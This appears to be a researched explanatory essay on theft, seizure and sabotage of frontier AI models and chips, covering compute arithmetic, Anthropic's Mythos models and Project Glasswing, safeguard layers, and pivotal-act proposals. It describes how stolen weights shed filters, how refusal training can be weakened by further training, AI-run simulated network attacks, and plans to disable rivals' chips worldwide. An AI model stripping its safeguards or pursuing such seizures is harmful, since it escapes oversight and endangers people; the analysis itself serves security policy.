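# Theft and seizure of frontier AI during development: why the same chips and models serve defence and attack, and what is proposed

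## What can be taken, and why the same hardware serves defence and attack

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability of its time. Companies such as Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek build these models by running specialised processors for weeks or months to produce a computer file. A rival company, a criminal group, a foreign state or the developer's own government may want to copy the file, or to confiscate or disable the file or the processors, possibly before the model is finished.

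A protective project uses frontier AI for defence, by repairing software, countering pathogens, or stopping someone else from building dangerous AI. It needs largely the same chips and models as a destructive project, which aims to attack, coerce or cause mass harm. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, for example, can both repair and attack software. Such technology is usually called dual-use. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, treats the popular comparisons with electricity and the printing press as too mild, and classes AI with dual-use nuclear, chemical and biological technology. Whether that classification is right depends a good deal on what the hardware does.

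### Weights, chips, training and inference

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called its weight, and the full set of weights distinguishes a trained model from an untrained one of the same design. During training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's mistakes (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). The long first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Post-training then refines the model for particular uses. Running the finished model on a question is called inference.

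Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, has 671 billion weights, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). It uses only 37 billion of them for any given token, because it sends each token through a few "expert" sub-networks and leaves the others idle. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. A model with a trillion weights takes up 500 gigabytes at four bits per weight, which fits on a pocket-sized drive, according to *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware.

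An AI chip is a processor for the arithmetic used in training and inference, which is mostly multiplying large grids of numbers (matrices). Nvidia's data-centre GPUs and Google's TPUs are the best-known kinds. *Compute* means the processing power these chips supply and, loosely, the chips themselves.

### The arithmetic does not depend on the purpose

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard way to count the operations a model performs. A network with N weights active on each token takes about 2N operations to process one token, because each active weight contributes one multiplication and one addition. Long prompts add some more. Training also needs a backward pass, which calculates how much each weight contributed to the error and takes about another 4N operations. Training therefore takes about 6N operations per token, or about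 6ND for D tokens.

That count does not depend on what the tokens are about. They may spell out a vaccine design, a patch for a web server or a plan for breaking into that server. The chip multiplies matrices in each case, and the same chip did so when the model was trained. This is the core of the claim that defence and attack share their inputs.

Suppose a developer trains a model with N = 10¹¹ active weights on D = 10¹³ tokens, and the run takes 90 days.

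- Training takes 6ND = 6 × 10²⁴ operations.
- Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the cluster performs about 7.7 × 10¹⁷ operations a second.
- Inference costs 2N = 2 × 10¹¹ operations a token, so at the same utilisation the cluster can generate about 3.9 million tokens a second.
- At 50 tokens a second for each running copy of the model, that is some 77,000 copies.

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, and generating one token takes about 2N. A cluster can therefore generate about 3D tokens, three times its training data, in the time the training run took, whatever the model's size. When training ends, the developer has enough hardware to run tens of thousands of copies at once, and so does anyone who takes both the cluster and the model's weights.

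Real inference usually falls short of this. DeepSeek needed 180,000 hours of Nvidia H800 chip time for every trillion training tokens, or about 1,540 tokens a second per chip, so the factor of three predicts about 4,630 for inference. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), a write-up by the team behind the serving software SGLang, gives DeepSeek's reported figures for its live service as 32,206 tokens read and 14,800 written per second on each eight-chip machine, or about 4,030 and 1,850 per chip. Reading therefore comes close to the prediction, while writing reaches around 40% of it. The SGLang team's own system, running on 96 H100 chips with fairly short prompts, wrote about 2,790 tokens a second per chip, or 60% of the prediction.

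The shortfall arises because a model can read a whole prompt in parallel but writes one token at a time, and for every step the chip has to fetch weights from memory again. The arithmetic units sit idle while the data arrives. When Epoch AI fitted its model of inference to 111 test runs, it found that the chips reached about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and only 30% of their rated memory speed. Raising total output also slows each copy. The SGLang team's high totals came with a gap of roughly a tenth of a second between tokens, or 10 tokens a second per copy instead of 50. The figure of 77,000 copies is therefore a ceiling. At DeepSeek's 40% it drops to about 31,000, and running every copy at full speed would cut it further. That is still a great many copies from a cluster that is small by current standards. At the rate DeepSeek got out of its chips, the 90-day run in the example needs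 only about 2,250 chips.

### What there is to take

A developer has more to lose than the file and the chips. The table lists the main targets.

| Target | Does taking it deprive the owner? | What else the taker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | No. The owner keeps the original and loses only exclusive use | Chips to run them, software that fits the model's design, some skilled staff |
| Technical secrets (training methods, code, chip designs) | No | Chips, data, staff and time for a training run or a production line |
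| Chips | Yes | Weights or a training programme, plus power, cooling and networking |
| Data centres | Yes | Physical or legal control of the site, electricity, operators, and passwords or keys for whatever the machines hold |
| Staff | Partly. The person leaves, but colleagues know much of the same | Chips, data and money |
| Outputs (the model's answers) | No, though producing them uses up serving capacity | A model of its own to train on the answers, and chips for that training |

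A thief can easily make any number of copies of stolen model weights, but needs chips to run them. Chips work for whoever has them, but they can't be copied, so the thief has to obtain every chip he uses.

How much a thief can do with a stolen model file depends on how many chips they have to run it. Epoch AI gives the example of Kimi K2.6, an openly downloadable Chinese model with a trillion weights, running on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. The rack has 13.4 terabytes of fast memory, enough to hold the file many times over, and Epoch AI estimates that it would produce about 400,000 tokens a second for prompts of moderate length. A thief with a single rack could therefore put a model of this size to serious use. But Nvidia had sold about 27,000 such racks by the end of 2025, and 21,000 of the successor. To match an owner with thousands of racks, the thief would have to obtain that hardware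 separately. Epoch AI explains in an essay on increasing returns that doubling the inference compute for a trained model doubles the number of copies that can run, and so doubles the output. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that a state's power will depend both on how capable its AI systems are and on how many chips it has to run them.

Stealing a model's weights saves the thief the cost of training, which is large but may be only about half of the developer's total spending on compute. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* argues that developers should spend roughly equal amounts on training and inference, because over a fairly wide range they can get the same performance with ten times more training compute and ten times less inference compute, or the reverse. A developer spending far more on one could therefore lower its total by shifting towards the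 other. If that is right, a thief who wants to use the model as widely as its owner does would still need the other half of the compute, to run it. But the trade-off may not hold at the extremes, and a thief with one narrow target, such as a particular power grid, does not need to match the owner's scale.

Stolen weights need chips to run, but chips are useful without stolen weights, since their holder can train a model or download one like Kimi K2.6. Weights also don't have to run on the make of chip they came from. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes a system of 384 Huawei Ascend processors built to serve large models such as DeepSeek-R1, which another company developed, and software that converts programs written for Nvidia's chips. A country short of Nvidia hardware can therefore still run a copied model if it has enough other suitable chips.

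A model's safeguards are the refusal training, filters and access rules that limit what it will do for a user. The filters and access rules are part of the developer's service, so a thief who takes the weights does not take them too. Refusal training is built into the weights, but anyone who has the weights can weaken it by training the model further.

### Theft, seizure, diversion, distillation and sabotage

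People often call both theft and seizure "stealing AI", but they differ in ways that matter for law and for defence. *Theft* is taking weights, technical secrets or chips without the owner's consent and without legal authority, as when an employee copies files to a private account or an intruder downloads them. *Seizure* is taking possession or control by state power or force. The state may be foreign or the developer's own, and the seizure may be legal, so the security measures that stop a thief do little against it.

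*Diversion* means moving chips, or access to them, to someone whom export rules bar from having them, for instance by buying through a front company or renting out a data centre across a border. The original seller may be willing and is paid, so the wronged party, if there is one, is the government that wrote the rules.

*Distillation*, training one model on the outputs of another, is an ordinary engineering method. Bengio and colleagues describe a "student" model that learns to imitate the answers of a strong "teacher". DeepSeek used its own R1 series as a teacher for V3 in a post-training stage that took 5,000 chip-hours, or about $10,000 at the rental price DeepSeek assumed. Distillation is disputed when a competitor collects answers from another company's model on a large scale, against the terms of service. The competitor does not obtain the model's weights, and whether this counts as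 theft is contested.

*Sabotage* delays a rival without taking its models or chips, so it can appeal to someone who could never use them. Hendrycks and colleagues describe methods ranging from covert operations that spoil a training run to physical damage to a data centre. Sabotage works much better on chips than on weights, since an owner with a spare copy of the weights loses very little.

### The comparison with uranium enrichment

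Hendrycks and colleagues liken AI chips to uranium, the material states had to control if they wanted to control nuclear weapons. Enrichment is a closer comparison than the metal itself, because the same centrifuges can produce reactor fuel or weapons material. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% of the fissile isotope uranium-235. Power reactors mostly run on fuel at 3 to 5%, and weapons use material at around 90%, which an operator can reach by repeatedly feeding the product back through the centrifuges. Uranium at 4% has already had roughly two thirds of the separation work that weapons material needs.

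AI training follows a similar pattern. Pre-training, which gives a model its general ability, took 2,664,000 of the 2,788,000 chip-hours in DeepSeek-V3's final training. Post-training, which steers that ability towards particular uses, took less than 0.2% of the chip-hours. That share is probably higher in newer models, since Bengio and colleagues report that developers now get more of their improvement from post-training. Whoever takes a general model after pre-training gets the result of most of the work and needs comparatively little computing to redirect the model.

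The comparison with uranium enrichment fails in at least three ways, each of which makes AI harder to control. First, inspectors can measure enrichment. Uranium at 4% is reactor fuel and can't be made into a bomb without further enrichment, while uranium at 90% is weapons-grade. No similar measurement exists for a general model, which can switch from finding flaws to fix them to finding flaws to exploit them with a change of instructions. Second, uranium can't be copied. Its owner can detect a missing kilogram by weighing what is left, but stealing a model's weights leaves the original in place. Third, centrifuges have few buyers, whereas Nvidia had sold 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips by the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Export officers have to find the worrying buyers among a very large number of ordinary sales.

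Chips are reasonably comparable to centrifuges because they are physical, countable and hard to make. Weights are more like a bomb design, except that they can be used as soon as they are loaded onto suitable hardware.

### Where the uses come apart

The claim that defence and attack need the same things is strongest for large general models, and it weakens in several ways.

Chip designers can limit a chip's usefulness for training models more than for running them, but the same chip can still serve both defence and attack. Nvidia's H20, a chip the company cut down to satisfy US export limits on China, performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, about 15% of the H800's 1,979 trillion. That makes it a poor chip for training. It is much better at running models than the ratio suggests, because generating tokens depends so heavily on memory. LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) reports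 that machines with H20 chips at the Chinese company Ant Group each served DeepSeek-R1 at 5,700 output tokens a second, nearly 40% of what DeepSeek got from a machine with H800s. This comparison is rough because the two services ran different software and different prompts.

Small specialised models are another exception. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ operations to train, a thousandth of what the language model GPT-3 needed in the same year (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*). Similar tools could help someone develop biological weapons. That person doesn't need to steal from a frontier developer, and guarding big clusters won't stop them. Pilz and colleagues still forecast that most dangerous capabilities will appear first in large general models.

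The choice of training data can also help separate defensive from offensive uses. Bengio and colleagues note that developers can remove examples containing dangerous knowledge before training. How well this works must depend on the field. A chemistry assistant can probably do without recipes for nerve agents, but it is much harder to see how a model could learn to repair security flaws without learning what they are.

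Scale may matter most, because an attacker may need only one working intrusion while defenders have to check everything. The same number of copies of the same model may therefore not help both sides equally. Pilz and colleagues suggest that the largest developers can use their better models and larger stock of inference compute to protect others against weaker models. But they caution that even a very capable protein predictor may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker model designed. They also show why a lead in scale is only a temporary barrier. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of that. The leaders move ahead in the meantime, but the older capability keeps getting cheaper for both defenders and attackers.

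## Claude Mythos Preview: one model for repairing and attacking software

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model, and said it would not offer it to the public. According to Anthropic's launch statement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could outdo nearly all human experts at finding vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software that someone could misuse, and at writing exploits, which are working code that misuses those flaws. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread before long, and wanted better safeguards before it released a model of this kind widely. In the meantime it gave the model to selected defenders so that they could repair important software before attackers had anything similar.

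Anthropic did not set out to build a hacking tool. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) attribute the model's hacking skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision. They add that the same improvements made it better at both patching and attacking software. If they are right, a developer who wants a model that repairs software well will probably get one that also attacks it well.

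Models do not always gain the two skills together, though. Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's next-best model, was already good at finding and fixing flaws but almost useless for writing exploits. When Carlini and colleagues gave it known flaws in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, it produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181. The test left out some of Firefox's other defences, so these exploits alone would not have taken over an ordinary user's computer. Still, Anthropic briefly had a model that was much more useful for defence than for attack. Its successor was good at both, which nobody had intended.

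### From reading code to proving a flaw

Carlini and colleagues put a copy of a program and its source code, the text that programmers write, on a machine cut off from the internet and ask the model to find a security flaw. The model first rates how likely each file is to contain one. The researchers then assign copies of the model to separate files, starting with the most likely. Each copy reads the code, guesses what might go wrong, runs the program to test the guess, and tries again if the guess fails. It then either reports that it found nothing or describes a flaw and includes a demonstration that others can repeat. Another copy checks whether the flaw is real and important. Human specialists check the most serious reports before Anthropic sends them to the software's maintainers.

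Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker remotely crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. That search took a thousand runs, cost under $20,000 in total, and produced several dozen other findings. In FFmpeg, a widely used program for handling video, the model found a 16-year-old flaw in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times. The maintainers have since fixed both flaws.

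An attacker could follow the same steps. The last step, building a working exploit, is also useful to defenders, even though they can correct a program without breaking into it. Carlini and colleagues describe a flaw in another operating system, FreeBSD, that they might have dismissed after reading the code, because a standard protection normally stops attacks of that type. Building the exploit showed that the protection did not apply there. Exploits also help to identify false alarms, which waste the time of people reading the reports. Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, attributes the model's low rate of false alarms partly to its skill at exploits, so removing that skill would make the model worse at defence.

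Observers disagree about which skill improved most. The think tank IAPS sees the main advance as the discovery of unknown flaws, in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic was most worried by the model's ability to turn flaws into exploits and combine those exploits into complete attacks. Epoch AI's evidence favours the second view. It combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months.

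The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 large software organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. However, Anthropic had just offered defenders up to $100 million in free use of its model, and OpenAI's Daybreak programme added to the spending, so older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The startup AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic publicised, though recognising a published flaw is easier than finding an unknown one. In curl, a heavily checked data-transfer library, Mythos Preview found only one minor vulnerability. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models.

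If widely available models find flaws nearly as well as Mythos Preview, defenders can do much of their work without it. The restricted model then mainly adds the ability to exploit flaws, which would be more useful to a thief than to most defenders.

### What the defenders found and fixed

Anthropic called its defensive programme Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, in sectors such as power, water and healthcare, according to a summary of its post *Expanding Project Glasswing*.

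In a progress report of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said it and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6.

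Progress was much slower in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and whose maintainers are often volunteers. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 such projects itself.

| Stage reached by 22 May 2026 | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people, mostly at outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Genuine flaws among those checked | 1,587 |
| Genuine, and confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
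| Reported to maintainers, including 175 that nobody had checked first | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Maintainers had fixed about one in seven of the serious flaws that Anthropic reported to them. A fix took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Most of the reports were recent, so Anthropic expected many more patches.

Later figures give limited support to that hope. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked Anthropic's public ledger nearly five months after the launch. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities. Of 26,153 findings of every severity, the ledger listed 202 as fixed and Anthropic's dashboard listed 421. Both figures are below 2% of the findings, but most of these had not yet reached a maintainer.

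Garrity also found that Claude had rated the flaws too severely. Of the findings rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude put 91.5% in the top two severity categories, while maintainers put 51.3% in them. In April, by contrast, Anthropic's contractors had given the same rating as the model in 89% of 198 reports. The samples differ, and a maintainer may know that a flaw is in a part of the program no attacker can reach. The early totals of serious flaws are probably too high, but even half as many would be a lot of work for volunteers.

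Outsiders cannot check most of this. Schneier objects that Anthropic withholds the details and asks people to trust it. Anthropic's reason is fair, since over 99% of the flaws were unpatched in April and publishing them would have helped attackers. It published cryptographic fingerprints of some reports so that it can later prove it had them, but the fingerprints can't show whether the flaws are serious.

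### A simulated attack on a company network

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether the model could carry out a whole attack, not just exploit one flaw. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes The Last Ones, a simulated company network that AISI built. A complete attack on it takes 32 steps, from scouting the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates a human would need about 20 hours. AISI instructed the model to attack and allowed it up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

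Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had completed it. Mythos Preview got through 22 steps on average, against 16 for Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. The improvement is probably real, because the newer version also completed a second simulated attack, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier version had never completed it. With so few attempts, the difference on The Last Ones alone could easily be due to chance. Epoch AI treats the newer version as the one that Glasswing's partners had. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, so Anthropic was already not the only developer with a model that could do this.

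The attempts were also cheap. Once partners' free credits ran out, Anthropic's price was $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written, so the limit of 100 million tokens would cost between $2,500 and $12,500. AISI found that results were still improving at that limit.

The test was easier than a real attack because the model started with access to the network, no security staff worked against it, and it was not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had been given access, and that the test could not show whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

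### Where repair and attack part

Attackers and defenders do the same work until they prove that a flaw exists. After that, a defender has to write a fix that breaks nothing else, test it, release it, and wait for users to install it, while an attacker needs only one worthwhile target that has not installed it.

Releasing a patch can help attackers for a while, because the change to the code shows where the flaw was. Carlini and colleagues say that turning such public information into an exploit used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks. In two examples they describe, Mythos Preview did it within a day, for less than $2,000 each time. Users therefore have less time to install an update safely.

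Defenders have advantages of their own. They have permission to examine the software, can crash a test copy as often as they like, and usually have the source code. They can also scan a program before releasing it, when no users are exposed. An attacker has to get into somebody else's network and stay unnoticed there. AISI's simulation mostly removed those difficulties.

How quickly flaws get fixed also depends on who owns the code. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a scanning product for businesses, customers used Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributes this speed largely to customers fixing their own code. Open-source projects have the same kinds of flaws, but Anthropic must report each one to maintainers who may not have time to deal with it.

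### The same weights with different safeguards

In May Anthropic still held that no company had safeguards strong enough to release such a model to the public, but on 9 June it released one. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes two products with the same underlying model: Claude Fable 5 for the public, and Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, for a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic did the same on 1 September with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share "identical model weights" according to its *System Card* (2026), the technical report on that release.

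The difference is mostly in the filters around the model. While Fable 5.1 works on a request, a small detector called a probe reads the model's internal signals and flags anything that looks related to hacking. A separate language model then examines the flagged exchanges, and the service uses both results to determine whether to block them. On most interfaces, blocked requests go to the older Claude Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's security tests, the filters triggered so consistently that Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8. With the safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 wrote working exploits in 245 of 250 attempts on the Firefox test.

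Anthropic also tries to separate defence from attack by the type of material a user submits. Fable 5.1 will look for flaws in source code, but the filters block searches in compiled programs, the machine-readable form in which companies usually ship software. Defenders generally have the source code of their own products, which attackers generally lack. The rule is rough, because attackers can read open-source code too and some defenders need to check compiled programs they bought. Anthropic accepts that the filters will block some harmless work.

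The rules are looser for vetted users. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reported that Anthropic was limiting Mythos 5.1 to certain US organisations. On 6 October, Anthropic opened an expanded programme with three levels of access. Security professionals can apply through it to use the company's most capable models, including Mythos 5.1, with fewer filters.

This arrangement controls customers, who reach the model only through Anthropic's service. Stephane Nachez, in *Same model, different safeguards*, describes the June filters as a layer, separate from the weights, that Anthropic applies when the model runs. A stolen copy of the weights would not include that layer.

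| | Fable 5.1 customer | Mythos 5.1 customer | Thief with the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underlying model | Same | Same | Same |
| Filters | All | Fewer, in approved fields | None |
| Refusal training | Present | Present | Present until weakened |
| Who controls access | Anthropic | Anthropic, after vetting | The thief |
| Who supplies the chips | Anthropic or a cloud company | Anthropic or a cloud company | The thief |

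During development Anthropic also keeps a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has no safeguards, to measure what the model can do. A thief who found that file would not have to weaken the refusal training. Anthropic says bypassing Fable 5.1's safeguards is extremely difficult, though not impossible, but that judgement is about customers using the service.

A government can get the more permissive version without stealing it. Axios reported in June that Anthropic was deploying Mythos 5 to defenders in collaboration with the US government. In April, Anthropic said it was discussing the "offensive and defensive cyber capabilities" of Mythos Preview with US officials. Those talks alone are not evidence that any US agency has used these models for attack, because Anthropic did not say whether officials wanted to use them that way or to learn what an enemy could do with them.

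### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more in the long run, but say attackers may gain first. They compare the model with fuzzers, programs that feed software large amounts of random input until something crashes. When fuzzers came into wide use, people feared they would help attackers. Fuzzers did help attackers, but they have since become a standard tool of defence. The comparison is incomplete, because fuzzers only find crashes, and turning a crash into an attack still took an expert. Mythos Preview does both. Anthropic engineers with no security training have asked it for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning, so it may increase the number of people who can attack software.

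A tool that speeds up both sides equally can still favour attackers for a time. Suppose defenders take 300 days to find a flaw, 14 days to patch it and 60 days to get the patch to users, or 374 days in all. Attackers take 400 days to find the flaw and write an exploit, so users have the patch 26 days before the exploit is ready. If a new model makes finding flaws and writing exploits a hundred times faster for everyone, attackers are ready after 4 days. Defenders find the flaw after 3 days but still need 74 days to patch it and distribute the patch, so users are exposed for 73 days.

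These figures are invented, except for the two weeks for a patch, which is Anthropic's average. Attackers gain if both sides get the model at about the same time and patching stays slow, and they gain most against old systems that nobody updates. Defenders gain if they patch quickly, scan new code before releasing it, or get the model well before attackers do. In the example, a head start of 73 days would be enough.

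Project Glasswing was an attempt to provide such a head start. Based on Epoch AI's estimate, the head start might have lasted about seven months for exploit writing if other developers had kept to the earlier trend, though GPT-5.5 had already closed part of the gap. Theft would cut it short, because someone who copied the weights in April 2026 would have had the model's full abilities as soon as they found chips to run it on. At that time, almost none of the flaws the model had found had a patch.

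## What a rival gains by taking an unfinished model, and whether security speeds the race

A thief may get only one good chance at a frontier model, because the victim will tighten its security afterwards. Whether the attempt is worthwhile depends on what the thief can do with the copy. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee reviews the possible uses and concludes that several are worth less than they seem.

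### What a stolen model is good for

A thief would probably lose money selling the model to the public. The owner runs the same model on more chips and at a lower cost, so it can undercut the thief. If the owner had not yet released the model, it could release it in response. A public service would also expose the thief. Developers can train a model to react in a set way to a secret phrase, then type the phrase into a suspicious service and check for that reaction.

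Running the model without safeguards is worth much more. A thief with the weights of Claude Fable 5.1, for instance, would have a far better hacking tool than Anthropic's ordinary customers can buy. The Cipher Brief opinion article *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* notes that the Chinese military already uses openly available American models and would probably use stolen ones too.

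The gain from resale is more doubtful. Banerjee guesses that another state might pay $100 million or more for stolen weights, but only states already trying to build such systems would bid, and they would not pay much for a model only slightly better than one they could download for free. They would also have to trust the seller not to sell the same weights to their enemies.

A model's weights reveal its design but not the training data, the training methods or the failed experiments, so a rival who steals them learns only part of how to build the next model. Banerjee says a model trained on its developer's internal documents might be an exception, because it could repeat trade secrets if asked. A reader who replied to the post doubted that current models contain many such secrets. Someone who can copy the weights probably also has access to the training code, and would learn more from that.

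The thief also avoids the training run, which matters most to a country that has the money for one but can't buy the chips.

### Why the months before release tempt a thief most

Companies use their newest models internally for months before releasing them. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) gives the example of an OpenAI model that reached gold-medal standard in a leading mathematics competition in the summer of 2025, when its public release was still months away. A rival who steals only released models stays behind, because the owner is already using the next one. To catch up, the rival has to steal a model before it is released.

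Theft matters most if the model speeds up AI research. Suppose the model makes a rival's research k times as fast, and the rival would otherwise have waited m months for something comparable. The theft then gains the rival (k − 1)m months of progress. Banerjee imagines a model with k = 5, which would gain the rival 40 months of progress if it would have waited ten months, or eight if it would have waited two. No other use of the weights grows in this way, because the thief can use the extra progress to build a successor and never needs to steal again.

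The formula also implies that a thief gains more by stealing a model earlier. Suppose a developer keeps a model internal for four months, and a comparable free model appears six months after the release. A thief who takes the weights on the first day has ten months of exclusive use, while one who waits for the release has six.

A factor of five is only an assumption, and a thief would probably get less out of the model than its owner does. Research takes chips for experiments as well as ideas. The owner would also still be using the model, so the thief might only stop falling further behind. Delaney and Acharya are more worried about China, because it can build power stations and data centres quickly and so could make more of a stolen research system than the American owner could.

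A thief can also strike too early, because a half-trained model is worse than a finished one and the owner will soon replace it. The end of pre-training is a tempting time to steal a model, since most of the computing is done but the developer has not yet trained the model to refuse harmful requests. The model is also harder to secure at that stage, because developers are still changing it and many employees need access.

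All these gains shrink if anyone can soon download a model that is as good. The Cipher Brief, writing before July 2025, reported expert estimates that Chinese models were 7 to 10 months behind American ones. Those estimates are more than a year old and cover Chinese models rather than open ones, but several of the best open models are Chinese. On those figures, a stolen American model would have lost most of its advantage over freely available models within a year. The lag also varies by skill. On Epoch AI's estimate, even an open model that had kept up with the earlier trend in security tests would have been about seven months behind Mythos Preview. In April 2026, a thief who wanted a general assistant therefore had less to gain than one who wanted a model for developing exploits.

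### How a protective project looks from outside

Project Glasswing repairs software, which gives a rival little to fear. A more ambitious protective project would use advanced AI to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI. Writers on AI risk call such a decisive step a pivotal act. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, 2022) describes it as a single act large enough to move humanity from a dangerous path to a safer one. The usual example, from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, is burning all GPUs, the chips that other developers would need.

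To do this, the team would need a model good enough at hacking or engineering to reach machines in many countries, the chips to run it, a good deal of secrecy, and staff willing to break into other people's property. An aggressor would need the same things. The two differ in what they intend to do afterwards, which outsiders cannot inspect. The team can publish a promise, but its model will work just as well if the team breaks the promise, or if new managers or a government take over the project.

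A rival can gain by stealing or disabling the project early even if it thinks the team is probably honest. Suppose the rival would lose 10 by acting and 100 by leaving a hostile project alone. It then gains by acting early if it puts the chance of hostility above 10%.

Critch objects that intending to carry out a pivotal act does harm long before the act itself. Other labs would fear even an honest team, because such a drastic act could accidentally destroy the world. Their fear would push them to carry out a pivotal act of their own first. The team would also endanger its own employer. A chief executive who hires people prepared to override others' rights for the greater good has to wonder whether one of them will leave with the AI on a thumb drive and use it against the company.

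The team might not get the chance to act, because the nearest government could take over its offices and data centres if the team showed that it had such a model. Physical plans look especially hard to hide, since machines that could destroy chips around the world would require factories, suppliers and billions of dollars. Software is easier to hide, but it can't reach chips in a warehouse and has trouble reaching networks cut off from the internet. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's enrichment centrifuges, destroyed perhaps a tenth of them, even though it targeted one kind of equipment whose details its makers knew.

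People who defend pivotal acts have replied that the team could keep its model secret until the last moment, choose an act that governments would not see as an attack, or work for a government from the start. They also doubted that an agreement between governments was a better option. Governments had not managed to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, and an effective agreement on AI seemed even less likely. They argued that one team's plan might therefore be the best option available, even if it would probably fail.

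These replies help less than they first appear to. Secrecy makes seizure less likely but makes the team look much worse if anyone finds out. Working for one government removes the threat from that government but increases the threat from others. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AI Project?* raises a similar worry, that merging Western AI development into a single project might provoke larger and earlier attacks. Another reply is that well-meaning teams have no need to race each other, because each would be content for another to succeed, but this works only if the teams can recognise each other as well-meaning.

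Critch would rather spread the work among many states and companies. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes much more secure and a network of devices shuts down any equipment that seems to be running rogue AI. Each participant would build a part, so none would be trying to change the whole world alone. Yudkowsky answered that the plan sounds less frightening only because it is vague. He asked who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer, and what they would do to countries that refused. Those are fair questions, and a network that can disable computers anywhere could be used for attack as well as defence. Still, shared ownership lets participants watch one another from inside the project, which rivals of a single team can't do.

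### The argument that better security speeds the race

The chance of theft makes winning a race less valuable, so some writers conclude that better security could make racing worse.

Suppose two states are racing to build a powerful model. Let V be the value to a state of being the only one with the model, and L the value to a state when only its rival has it. Let q be the chance that the loser of the race immediately steals the model, which leaves the two states equally placed, each with value E.

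- Winning is worth (1 − q)V + qE.
- Losing is worth (1 − q)L + qE.
- The difference, which is the stake in winning, is (1 − q)(V − L).

E drops out because a successful theft leaves both states in the same position whoever won. With V = 100 and L = −50, security that cuts the chance of theft, q, from 0.8 to 0.1 raises the stake from 30 to 135, making winning four and a half times as important.

If even one state improves its security, both have more at stake in the race. Suppose E is 20 and one state cuts the chance of losing its model to 10%, while its rival's model remains 80% likely to leak. The secure state's stake rises from 30 to 86, because it can expect to keep what it builds. The rival's stake rises to 79, because it can no longer count on stealing the winner's model if it loses.

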